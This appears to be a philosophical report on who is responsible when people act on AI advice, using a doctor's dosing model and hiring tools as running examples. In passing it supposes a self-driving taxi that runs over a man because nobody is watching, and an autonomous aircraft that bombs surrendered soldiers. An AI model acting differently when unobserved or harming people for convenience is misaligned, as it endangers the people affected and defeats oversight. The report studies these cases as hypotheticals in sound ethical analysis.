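# Responsibility for decisions made with AI advice: opacity, non-determinism and the human duty to validate

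## The responsibility gap: the original argument and the case of advice

A responsibility gap arises when it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. The term comes from philosophical writing about machines that learn and then act on their own, such as planetary rovers and autonomous weapons. Much of the artificial intelligence that doctors, lawyers and officials use is an advisory tool, also called decision support, which recommends or informs while a human makes the decision. The usual view is that the human is responsible for checking the tool's output. That view is harder to apply when she cannot inspect the tool's reasoning and the same question can produce different answers.

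Suppose a hospital doctor asks a generative model, a system that composes written answers to questions, whether to halve a patient's dose of blood thinner. Too much of the drug can cause bleeding, and too little can let a clot form. On yes-or-no questions of this kind, the model is right 95 times in 100 and the doctor alone is right 85 times in 100. The model's answer is fluent, but she cannot see how the model reached it, and she may get a different one if she asks again. Now suppose the model wrongly answers yes, she halves the dose, and the patient has a stroke. The doctor (the user), the hospital that put the model into use (the deployer) and the company that built it (the developer) all contributed to this outcome.

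### What responsibility requires

Causing a harm is not enough to make a person responsible for it. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect has caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that she is to blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. Philosophers usually also require that the person could influence what happened (the control condition) and that she knew, or should have known, what mattered morally about the act (the epistemic condition).

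The epistemic condition is the more complicated of the two. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. At first sight, he is blameworthy only if he was aware of what he was doing, why it was wrong, what might result, and what else he could have done. If he mistook the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But if he made that mistake because he threw away the operating booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and does not excuse him.

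The doctor knows that she is halving a dose, that a wrong dose can do serious harm, and that she could leave the dose alone or ring a pharmacist. She does not know whether this particular answer is wrong. If she could have found out by spending a minute with the hospital's dosing guide, she resembles John with his unread booklet, but if she had no way of finding out, she has something closer to an excuse.

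Philosophers also disagree about how specific the foresight has to be. Some hold that a person must have believed her act could lead to exactly the kind of event that occurred, while others hold that a general belief that someone might get hurt is enough. Much of the responsibility gap depends on which view is right.

### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, put the problem in the form that later writers took up. His argument, with one step that he leaves unspoken, runs as follows:

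1. We can justly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had sufficient control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict or control its particular behaviour once it is at work.
3. The people who operate it cannot do so either.
4. The machine cannot bear the responsibility itself.
5. So, for some of the harm that such machines do, nobody is responsible.

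According to Matthias, the maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the device will do in normal use. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode. Sometimes neither the maker nor the operator has enough control to be responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss.

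In a second version of the case, the vehicle stores images of the terrain it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and learns from them to choose its own path. It falls into a hole again, but this time the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle chose its path using data it gathered after landing.

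Matthias traces the maker's loss of control through successive programming techniques. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct each one. An expert system built from explicit rules is harder to follow in operation, but its rules can still be read. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights rather than readable rules, so the only way to find out what it will do is to try it on test cases. If the system keeps learning in use, even testing becomes unreliable, because the system itself changes. It also learns by trial and error, which makes some mistakes unavoidable.

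Matthias argues that operators are in no better position, because they cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do, or one that works too fast and handles too many variables for them to follow, like the controller of 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. He thinks abandoning such machines is unrealistic because people will not give up what they offer, and he concludes that moral practice and law will have to change.

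The size of the responsibility gap depends on how much foresight we require of manufacturers. In one of Matthias's examples, a learning lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that event, but it could easily have predicted that a lift which learns by trial and error will sometimes leave people waiting. If such general foresight is enough, the epistemic condition seems to be satisfied, and the gap shrinks to cases in which even the kind of failure was a surprise. Matthias partly concedes this when he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers. But he does not accept statistics as a full answer. He writes that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this is no guarantee against error and so does not help with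 responsibility.

The doctor's 95 in 100 is a statistic of the same sort. Everyone involved knows in advance that about five answers in every hundred will be wrong, but not which ones. If a model's weights stay fixed while doctors use it, one part of Matthias's argument doesn't apply, because the system being tested doesn't keep changing. The part about unreadable weights still applies.

### Sparrow's version

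Matthias says little about why the machine itself could not be responsible. Robert Sparrow argues at length that it could not in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine makes no targeting error and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot had acted for the same reasons, we would charge the pilot with a war crime.

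Sparrow considers the programmers first. If they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, those who chose to deploy it accepted that risk. And the more a system learns and chooses for itself, the less its choices are the programmers' own. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. But if the weapon, unlike a shell, really selects its own targets, Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame the officer for the selection. The machine itself could be responsible only if it were a fit object of punishment, which requires that it can suffer in a way that moves us as human suffering does, and Sparrow sees no prospect of that for the foreseeable future. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy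 that their commanders do not control them, but too little understanding for us to hold them responsible.

He goes further than Matthias and concludes that it would be wrong to deploy such weapons at all, because fighting a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it.

The argument depends on a strong notion of autonomy, and Sparrow acknowledges that the weapons of his day did not have it. Where a weapon is merely unpredictable, he accepts that the comparison with artillery may be close enough and that the officer remains responsible. He adds that randomness does not make a machine autonomous. A generative model therefore does not choose its answer merely because it might give a different one a minute later. On Sparrow's terms, someone who relies on such a model is more like the artillery officer than the commander of a weapon that chooses its own targets.

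### Forms of responsibility, and liability without fault

The word "responsible" covers several relations between a person and an act. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Shoemaker, 2011) distinguishes three of them, and *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) applies them to decision support. An act is attributable to a person when it expresses her own judgement. She is answerable for it when others can ask her for her reasons, and accountable for it when others can blame or sanction her.

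In the doctor's case, some of these can be present without the others. Advice to halve the dose of a blood thinner depends on how the model weighed the risk of bleeding against the risk of clotting. If she adopts the advice without knowing how it did so, the decision expresses less of her judgement than her signature on the order suggests. If the patient asks why the dose changed, she can reply that the model is usually right. That is a reason to trust the model, but it doesn't explain the decision in his own case. She may still be to blame. Zeiser notes that a user who relied on an opaque system may be unable to justify a decision and still deserve blame for negligence.

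Matthias's gap concerns blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call it a gap in culpability. They distinguish it from a gap in moral accountability, as when a doctor cannot explain to a patient the reasons for her own diagnosis. In this report's terms, this is a failure of answerability, which can occur even when the diagnosis is correct.

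The distinctions also help clarify a disagreement about whether machines can be morally responsible. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, report a near consensus that they cannot. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, disagree. They imagine a self-driving taxi that runs over a man lying in the road because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. They argue that its conduct shows a lack of good will, which is enough for blame in the attributability sense. Even if they are right, this kind of blame does little for the stroke patient, because they grant that it implies neither that the machine deserves punishment nor that it owes anyone an explanation.

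Legal liability is a separate question from moral responsibility, though Matthias mostly treats them together. A legislature can make someone pay for a harm without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. The European Union does this for defective products, and *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly extended the regime to software. Under the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. This kind of liability still requires a defect, and one wrong answer from a model that is right 95 times in 100 is not obviously a defect. Where it does apply, the patient gets compensation, but that does not settle whether the doctor acted wrongly. Conversely, Matthias observes that nobody might be legally liable under German law for the stranded executive's loss, but one can still ask who is morally responsible.

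### When the machine only advises

In the cases that drive the original argument, the machine itself acts, as when a rover steers or a weapon drops its bombs. Trystan Goetze, in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the Blog of the APA, argues that the control condition fails for systems that decide mostly without needing a human's approval. The doctor's model cannot change the dose without her approval, because she writes the order and could have declined to. So Matthias's argument does not apply to her directly, though philosophers dispute whether the gap closes when a human makes the final decision.

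Matthias did consider human checking. Another of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers tuned it to avoid missing a cancer, which meant more false alarms. He says that having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it would be "the trivial solution", but he rejects it because the program was meant for places that have no expert. A hospital does have experts. But his other reason for doubting supervision, that the machine may have better information than its supervisor, still applies there, because on these questions the model is right more often than the doctor, even though she is an expert.

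Sparrow saw the same difficulty in military decisions. He wrote that human approval of every strike would avoid his dilemma for a while, but that a version of it returns when a fighter pilot fires at an icon that a computer has marked as hostile. The pilot makes the decision, but its quality depends on the accuracy of the marking. Responsibility could be shared with a human adviser, since a colleague who recommends a dose is answerable for the recommendation. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine cannot be answerable in this way, and that its output justifies belief or action only where some person accepts responsibility for it. In patient care, that person is likely to be the doctor.

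Is it fair to ask that of her? *Don't blame me* (2026) applies the usual conditions for responsibility to people who oversee AI systems. An overseer needs a real causal connection to the outcome and enough understanding of the situation, and she may end up a scapegoat if her responsibility has no clear limits. The doctor's causal connection is plain, but her understanding is the weak point, as the two accuracy figures show. If she overrules the model every time they disagree, her final answers are just her own, and she is right 85 times in 100. But when they disagree, the model is right at least three times in four. It is wrong only five times in 100, so she can be right against it in at most five cases. Since its total is ten higher than hers, it would then be right against her in 15 of 20 disagreements. If she is right against it in fewer than five, its share is higher still. Disagreement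 alone is therefore a poor reason to overrule the model. Yet if she never overrules it, her power to refuse makes no difference to any patient.

So she controls the order but knows little about when to use that control. What must she do before following the advice so that others can fairly ask her to explain the decision, and fairly blame her if it goes wrong?

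## Whether a human who makes the final decision closes the gap

The simplest answer is that no responsibility gap opens as long as a person makes the final decision. On this view, a model is a tool, and responsibility always stays with the people who build and use it. Critics reply that a person can make a decision, and even deserve blame for it, without having judged what mattered most in it.

### The tool view

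In *Piercing the AI veil*, Joanna Bryson (2025) objects that people discuss responsibility gaps as if AI were a newly discovered species whose effects we can only observe. She regards AI as a technology that people can design and use rightly or wrongly, and she thinks many use it to avoid responsibility. She and two co-authors had earlier called legal personhood for AI "the ultimate shell company", meaning that a firm could shift its liabilities onto an entity with nothing to lose.

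A common argument that software cannot be accountable is that accountability requires recognising other people's claims on one's conduct and caring about meeting them, and software that feels nothing cannot care. If we held the software responsible anyway, the people who designed, bought and supervised it would escape blame and have less reason to be careful.

Matthias and Sparrow also thought that the machine could not be responsible, so to answer them, defenders of the tool view must say which person is. Bryson does not simply choose the last person involved in the decision. She helped write a set of British robotics principles, published in 2011, that replaced Isaac Asimov's three laws for robots with five rules for people. Three of the rules concern developers and two concern owners and operators.

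The tool view is most persuasive against Matthias's premise that makers cannot predict or control what a learning machine does. The makers' lack of control is partly their own doing. A company chose to sell a model that answers dosing questions, and a hospital chose to put it on the ward. If knowing that some answers would be wrong is enough for blame, both are to blame.

Dina Babushkina makes a similar point about users in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*. She writes that users of AI, unlike people facing a gun or a hurricane, remain free and can get relevant information, so they may be to blame even for letting their own knowledge erode. Much depends on whether they really can get that information. In Babushkina's main example, someone must decide whether to take home an animal that she cannot see. A system with a high success rate gives her the probability that it is a dog rather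 than a wolf. But every wolf in the pictures used to build the system stood in snow, and the system relies on the snow. She is free to leave the animal where it is, but she cannot learn this from the output.

The tool view also rules out treating the doctor and the model as a team that shares responsibility for the decision. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* reports the objection that collaboration requires partners of similar status, capable of comparable intentions and moral responsibility. If the model is not such a partner, the doctor cannot pass part of the responsibility to it.

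### Whose values a recommendation expresses

Zeiser accepts that a human makes the final decision, but he worries about whose judgement it expresses. He imagines Susan, a recruiter with many applicants for one job. If she read every application herself, her choice would reflect what she values on her company's behalf. She wants a gender balance, sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skill first, and is wary of workaholics. She instead uses a tool that saves time by ranking the applicants and recommending the promising ones. She knows roughly how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education or handles her commitment to diversity.

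His argument for an attributability gap runs as follows:

1. A decision is a person's own, in the sense of attributability, to the extent that it reflects her value judgements.
2. A recommendation depends on value judgements about what to aim for, which means are acceptable, and how to weigh benefits against costs.
3. A user who does not know what those judgements are cannot endorse them.
4. If she follows the recommendation, they have a significant influence on the outcome.
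5. So the decision is less her own than it would have been if she had understood and endorsed them.

The second step is the important one, and an example shows why it is hard to avoid. Suppose a tool advises doctors whether to remove a suspicious mole. Removal makes sense when the chance of cancer multiplied by the harm of missing it exceeds the chance that the mole is harmless multiplied by the harm of a needless operation. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as operating needlessly, the tool should recommend removal when the chance of cancer is above 10%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. A patient with a 15% chance gets opposite advice in the two cases, although the medical facts are the same. A doctor who sees only the word "remove" doesn't know which ratio she accepts by following the advice.

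Sometimes it is hard to find anyone who chose the ratio. Zeiser discusses a neural network for breast cancer treatment that was trained on physicians' past decisions. It calculates how likely physicians would be to choose each possible treatment, and doctors can read the result as a recommendation. The recommendation combines the value judgements of many physicians, none of whom had this patient in mind. The developers chose to train on those decisions but may have had no view on how to weigh survival against side effects, so the decision may not express any particular person's judgement.

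Zeiser adds that even if the tool happens to favour the same qualities as Susan, the ranking doesn't express her judgement unless she knew what it favoured.

Borrowed values do not by themselves make a decision defective, since professionals have always applied standards they did not set. A doctor who follows a dosing guideline adopts a committee's view of how to trade bleeding against clotting, and a recruiter applies company policy. But the people who wrote the guideline considered the trade-off and can defend it, and the doctor can read what they decided. When she follows the model, there may be no one who considered the trade-off and can defend it, and no stated decision for her to read.

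It is also unclear how much the doctor's authorship matters, and Zeiser leaves open which decisions need it. In the dose example, the patient's values seem more important than the doctor's, since he is the one who would suffer the bleeding or the stroke. A patient who fears a stroke much more than bleeding has good reason to object if the advice weighed the two risks equally, even if the doctor would have done the same. The attributability gap matters here mainly because a doctor who does not know what trade-off she is making cannot ask the patient whether he accepts it.

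Zeiser considers three remedies. Developers could make a tool's values visible so that users can endorse or reject them, let users adjust those values, or build tools that describe the situation without recommending anything. The first depends on how far anyone can explain an opaque system. A generative model seems to make the second easy, because the doctor can write that this patient fears a stroke more than a bleed. But she can't easily tell whether that sentence changed the advice or only its wording. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, suggests that developers could design such systems to disclose the assumptions and value-laden considerations behind an answer. That would help her if the disclosure was accurate.

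### When the tool only describes

The third remedy looks the most promising. Roles seem clearly separate if the tool reports facts and the human supplies the values. For example, a system that labels a mole "potentially cancerous" leaves the doctor free to remove it, watch it or do nothing.

Zeiser argues that descriptions also involve value judgements. In the mole example, someone had to decide how likely cancer must be before the label appears, and that decision again depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. A tool that printed the probability would avoid this problem, but its developers would still have chosen what counts as a case, which patients to collect data from, and which standard of fairness, if any, the output should meet.

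Such choices can matter a great deal even when nobody intended them to. Zeiser cites work by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested commercial systems that classify faces by gender. The systems made more mistakes on darker faces and on women, and they did worst on darker-skinned women. Zeiser attributes this largely to unrepresentative training data and carelessness about racial bias. No dataset is neutral, because deciding which people it should represent is a value judgement.

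This part of his argument is weaker than the part about recommendations, and he partly concedes this. Everyone relies on scientific studies and other people's testimony, which also depend on choices the reader never sees. He thinks machine learning is worse because developers make many of these choices by intuition rather than by a formal method. He concludes that attributability comes in degrees.

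If so, the doctor can improve her position by asking the AI for estimates instead of a recommendation. Rather than asking whether to halve the dose, she can ask how likely this patient is to bleed on the present dose and how likely he is to have a stroke on half of it. She and the patient can then weigh the two risks themselves. The estimates may be wrong, and she may be no better able to check them, but the final choice will reflect more of her and the patient's judgement.

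### The tool's influence on the person deciding

Laura Crompton questions the assumption made so far that a human first receives the output and then separately decides. As Zeiser reports, she argues that decision support can make it hard to identify a purely human "decision-point". She also doubts that it is appropriate to blame users whose psychological biases lead them to rely too much on a tool.

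AI advice can influence what a person notices as well as what she concludes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of search engines, which affect what people see by ordering results. If Susan reads the first 20 applications carefully and never opens the rest, she chooses freely among those 20 people, but the ranking has in effect excluded everyone else.

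Generative models also influence users by writing like people. Klenk argues that fluent, responsive text tempts users to treat a system as a collaborator whose "judgments" they can defer to, even when they know that it understands nothing. *The Decision No One Authored*, a self-published paper on generative and decision-support systems, adds that the temptation grows as the systems improve. A good track record makes deference rational, and the user then feels less need to check when checking still matters. If a model is right 95 times in 100, the doctor has good reason to trust it, but that trust makes her less likely to notice the five times it is wrong.

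But influence alone does not excuse anyone. A senior colleague's opinion would also influence the doctor, perhaps more strongly, and we would still call the order hers. Crompton's point is strongest when the doctor could not have been expected to resist the influence, for instance because nobody had warned her about the bias or because the hospital gave her 30 seconds per patient. If she knew about the bias and had time to think first, she seems more like the person in Babushkina's account who let her own knowledge erode.

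### What a final decision supplies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's taxonomy allows a more exact description of what the human adds. It includes two forms of responsibility besides culpability and moral accountability.

Public accountability requires officials to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court, which can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that digital systems have moved discretion from the caseworkers who meet citizens to the programmers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who manage the data. Many of these programmers and analysts work for private contractors, who may be unwilling to disclose how their systems work. A citizen who receives a wrong decision may not find out whom to ask about it.

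Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals before anything has gone wrong. People can fail to recognize this duty. For example, a manager at a technology company may sincerely believe that the side effects of her product are not her concern. People can also fall short even when they know their duty. Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know their legal duties and still break the law because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

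| Gap | What is missing | What a final human decision supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A person with control over the act, but not necessarily the knowledge that blame requires |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the reasons | A person to ask, who may know only that the tool is usually right |
| Public accountability | An official who can justify the decision to a forum | An official to summon, but not the programmers and analysts who shaped the decision |
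| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and can fulfil it | A clear duty for one person, but not the training or time to carry it out |

So a final human decision closes the culpability gap fully in some cases and only partly in others. In the dose example, the doctor's signature closes it fully only if she could have discovered the error.

The human's presence may even widen the active responsibility gap. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports growing evidence that people who use AI feel less responsible for the consequences of their decisions. If the doctor assumes the developer has tested the model on patients like hers, and the developer assumes the doctor will catch the model's mistakes, each has a reason to do less.

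The way people assign blame and credit is also unfair. Klenk describes an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that someone who writes with the help of generative AI can be blamed for errors but does not earn matching credit for successes. Similarly, people will credit the model if its advice saves the doctor's patient, but will ask why she didn't check the advice if it harms one.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want people to design whole systems of humans and machines for "meaningful human control". In Zeiser's summary, this requires that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons, and that some person in the chain understands it well enough and is willing to take responsibility for how it performs. He also reports Herman Veluwenkamp's objection that "relevant reasons" could mean either the reasons that move a particular person or the reasons that hold for anyone. A hospital that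 tuned its model to a sound national guideline could satisfy the second reading even if the advice ignored what the doctor and patient in a given case care about. *The Decision No One Authored* argues that meaningful human control can ensure that we can trace the outcome to a person, but that she may never have judged the terms on which the system framed the choice, in which case holding her responsible comes close to scapegoating.

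### Sceptical replies

Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard, deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) reports Tigard's view that we are used to assigning responsibility in complicated situations and have several ways of doing it. For instance, we hold pet owners responsible for damage their animals do, even when the owner had no direct control over the animal and could not foresee the harm.

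The pet example shows only that we can make an owner pay, or expect her to apologise and put things right, without showing that she did anything wrong. If her placid old dog bites a visitor for the first time, she owes the visitor something, but few people would think badly of her. The example is a good model for compensating the stroke patient, but not for blaming anyone.

Bleher and Braun take a middle position. They think the usual problem in hospitals is that responsibility is spread over too many people, and that a gap appears only when institutions manage this badly. In Germany, they note, a head physician is legally responsible for her department and the hospital's management for staff and equipment, and a patient may also sue the attending physician personally. Using AI adds the developer to this list. The risk is a bystander effect, in which everyone could act but nobody feels responsible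 enough to do so. On this account, the stroke patient's problem would be finding out which of several responsible people failed him.

Others argue that the gap exists but predates AI. *Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) holds that the AI version reduces to the problem of many hands and collective agency, which arises whenever many people contribute to a result that no single person controlled. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in culpability long before machine learning, but they think opacity makes the problem worse by making the outcome harder for any individual to foresee. The dose example supports them, because it involves only three parties, and even if we knew exactly what each had done, we might find that none could have recognised the answer as wrong.

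Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that gaps in culpability exist but argue that they can be harmless. Bridges and buildings sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and we regard these collapses as accidents and keep building. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the argument, a society may likewise accept a technology if it reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person involved, and keeps failures as rare as technically feasible.

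The doctor's model lowers the total risk, since it makes five mistakes in 100 questions and she makes 15. But suppose all five of its mistakes concern patients with kidney disease, and she would have answered those questions correctly. The ward as a whole is safer with the model, but those patients are in more danger, and the two accuracy figures don't show this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the argument also rests on a disputed assumption, since nobody has yet settled which precautions are reasonable for AI, as engineers have for bridges. Even so, if the hospital had looked for such patterns and the doctor had made the checks she could, it seems right to call the stroke an accident for which no one is to blame, though the patient would still be entitled to an explanation.

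Part of this dispute is about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, divide theories into two kinds. In the first, a person is responsible because she had certain capacities, such as control and knowledge, whatever others think. In the second, which goes back to Peter Strawson's work in 1962, our practices of resenting, blaming and forgiving determine who is responsible. They examined seven authors and found none who combined the second view with belief in a gap. This makes sense, because if blame creates responsibility, a gap closes as soon as people settle on someone to blame. But defenders of the second view usually require that the blame be fitting, so that responsibility doesn't depend only on what most people think. It is hard to see how blaming the doctor could be fitting if she had no means of discovering the error, so what she could have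 known still matters on the second view.

### A recruiter who follows a biased ranking

Hiring tests these positions differently, because the error may lie in the values themselves. In an example from *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, an executive, Herbert, interviews, ranks and chooses the candidates himself, without any tool, and a panel finds him responsible for discriminating against an applicant because of her ethnicity. If the panel is right, the ranking expressed his judgement, he can be asked to defend it, and he deserves blame.

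Suppose that Susan's tool marks down people with gaps in their employment, including many women who left work to raise children. She follows the ranking and hires a man. The bias is not hers, since she wanted a gender balance and would have rejected the rule if she had known. The tool view is right that the tool is not responsible either. Bryson points out that some developers deliberately build biased systems, and if that happened here, the developer is plainly to blame. If the bias came from old hiring records that nobody examined, it may not reflect anyone's considered judgement, although several people could have prevented it.

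Whether Susan is to blame depends on what she could see. Suppose all the applicants are equally qualified and half are women. If the ranking puts 17 men in the top 20, she should not ignore that warning, and saying that the computer ranked them would not excuse her. But if the top 20 contains 11 men and nine women, she has no reason to suspect bias. Over 100 such vacancies, the same split would produce 1,100 men and 900 women, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 times. Only someone who collects the results can see this pattern, and that is more likely to be her employer than Susan. She could examine every ranking carefully and still pass on the bias each time.

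## Opacity, and whether the user needs to know the system's reasons

Susan could have caught the bias if she had seen that the tool marked applicants down for gaps in their employment. But the tool was opaque, meaning its user could not find out why it gave a particular output. Some philosophers think a user cannot fairly bear responsibility for following such a tool unless she gets its reasons. Others think a good enough record in tests can take the place of reasons.

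### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity, as Durán and Jongsma report in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). A company or government may keep a system's workings secret, the user may lack the training to understand them, or the system may be so large and complex that even its developers cannot follow it.

A contract can end secrecy, and a training course can help the user, but neither does much to reduce the opacity that comes from complexity. If the developer of the dosing model published everything, the doctor would still have only the unreadable weights that Matthias described.

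Ending secrecy would still be useful. A developer knows what data it used and may know how accuracy varies between groups of patients. If the hospital learned that most of the model's errors involved patients with kidney disease, it could stop using it for those patients.

But this is knowledge about the model in general, and the doctor needs to know why it gave this answer, for example whether it failed to account for the patient's latest kidney test. Knowing that a language model composes text using patterns from its training data doesn't help her tell whether this answer is right, because that is true of its right and wrong answers alike. In the wolf example, a display that highlighted the snow in the picture would reveal the problem, but knowing that the developers trained the system on photographs would not.

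### The argument for giving the user reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a responsible user often needs this second kind of knowledge. They mean responsibility in the sense of deserving blame or praise. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a high-stakes decision wrongs someone, there should be a person who is responsible for it.
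2. This often requires a human who makes the particular decision, because nobody further back can fairly bear the responsibility.
3. That human is directly responsible only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the description that matters morally.
4. When she disagrees with an opaque system and her own reasons are not conclusive, she is not in that position.
5. If she had the system's reasons, she would be.
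6. So decision-support systems should often give reasons for their recommendations.

They support the first step by pointing out that people who expect blame have an incentive to be careful, and that victims should be able to demand an apology and amends. They compare April, who is rejected by a hiring system because she is a Black woman, with Berta, who is harmed by a natural disaster. If the responsibility gap remains, neither has anyone to blame, but April's case seems different because people built and used the system that harmed her.

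For the second step, they argue that developers may have tested for bias and found none, because it appears only for an unusual combination of traits. The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*, a short version of the argument by Eva Schmidt, one of Baum's co-authors, adds that the employer may have relied on an independent body that certified the system as free of bias. The developers and the employer may therefore be blameless, but that does not yet make the user a better candidate for responsibility. If nobody could foresee the failure after testing many cases, a user with a single case in front of her seems even less likely to. The argument therefore depends on what an explanation could add.

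The third step is a version of the epistemic condition. Suppose Herbert, the manager from the earlier hiring example, now uses a system that is biased against April, but he has good reason to think it is unbiased. He knows that he is rejecting her, but not that he is discriminating against her. If an explanation listed her race as a reason and he rejected her anyway, he would know he was discriminating. More often, the explanation would list her college, hobbies and postcode. Those should make him suspicious, and he could then check how the system rated similar candidates.

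### Herbert's disagreement with the system

The fourth step depends on a more detailed version of the case. Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most applicants, has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. The system puts her in the top ten but not the top three. Herbert knows that a trustworthy organisation has certified the system as reliable, but also that such systems can have hidden biases. His reasons for preferring April are good, but weak enough that a contrary recommendation should make him reconsider.

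The system may be wrong, perhaps because it is biased against Black women. Or it may have detected something Herbert missed, for instance that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. He cannot tell which, so Baum and colleagues conclude that either choice would be arbitrary. He may wrong April by following the system or harm the company by overruling it. Even a malicious Herbert who wanted to hire someone unsuitable would not know whether to follow the system.

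If Herbert had the system's reasons, he could compare them with his own. He may have misread April's CV and credited her with experience she lacks, which he can check. Or he and the system may agree on the facts but not on their significance. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system gives April no credit for the degree and also counts the bribe as evidence against her integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, takes the bribe as a sign of a rich and well-connected family that could be useful to the company. If he were told only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he would not know whether the bribe counted against her or only cancelled the credit for her degree. He needs to know which facts counted, whether they counted for or against April, and how heavily.

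Baum and colleagues reject the objection that disagreement is too rare to matter, arguing that a tool which supports good decisions only when it agrees with the user would be pointless. This underrates the value of agreement. If the doctor's errors and the model's errors are independent, both are right in about 81 cases out of 100 and both are wrong in fewer than one, so an answer they share is right about 99% of the time. She can then spend her time on the other 18 or 19 cases, and can sometimes resolve a disagreement without the model's reasons by calling the pharmacist or checking the dosing guide. In practice the same cases are probably hard for both, which makes agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right, but the tool still helps her decide which cases to check.

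Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a track record can also make the choice less arbitrary. It does in the dose example, because the model is right in at least three out of four disagreements. If the doctor follows the model and the patient has a stroke, she did not know she was harming him, but she knew she was accepting up to a one-in-four chance of being wrong, and she can be responsible for taking that risk. Herbert has no such figure, because a company rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so the argument is stronger for hiring than for dosing.

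### Tested accuracy in place of reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has never met the standard of explainability that critics set for machines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors' judgement is often opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to say how she weighed them, and the account she gives afterwards may be a rationalisation.

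London adds that plausible explanations have sometimes harmed patients. For example, surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from women with cancer, because they believed on theoretical grounds that this made recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. He concludes that regulators should limit each system to the specific tasks that tests have shown it performs accurately, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk.

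London applies this to a well-known case that others use to argue for interpretable models. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. In the data, they did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted the chance of death under standard treatment, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care. That seems correct, but someone has to notice the mistake before it harms patients, and this is easier with a model that people can read. The case shows why developers and hospitals should inspect models, but it doesn't show that a doctor needs reasons for each answer.

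The comparison with aspirin is less convincing. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even a fixed model can go out of date. In the paper's example, an algorithm learns to associate living in a district that has a toxic factory with a higher risk of serious cancer. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm now overdiagnoses patients from the district, and some have unnecessary surgery. London also wants hospitals to keep reassessing accuracy, so the objection applies mainly to relying on old tests.

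A doctor who prescribes aspirin may not know how it works, but she can say what she is prescribing it for, what the trials found and which patients should avoid it. The dosing model has also been tested, but it gives her recommendations without a rule that she could state to the patient.

### Whether reliability justifies belief

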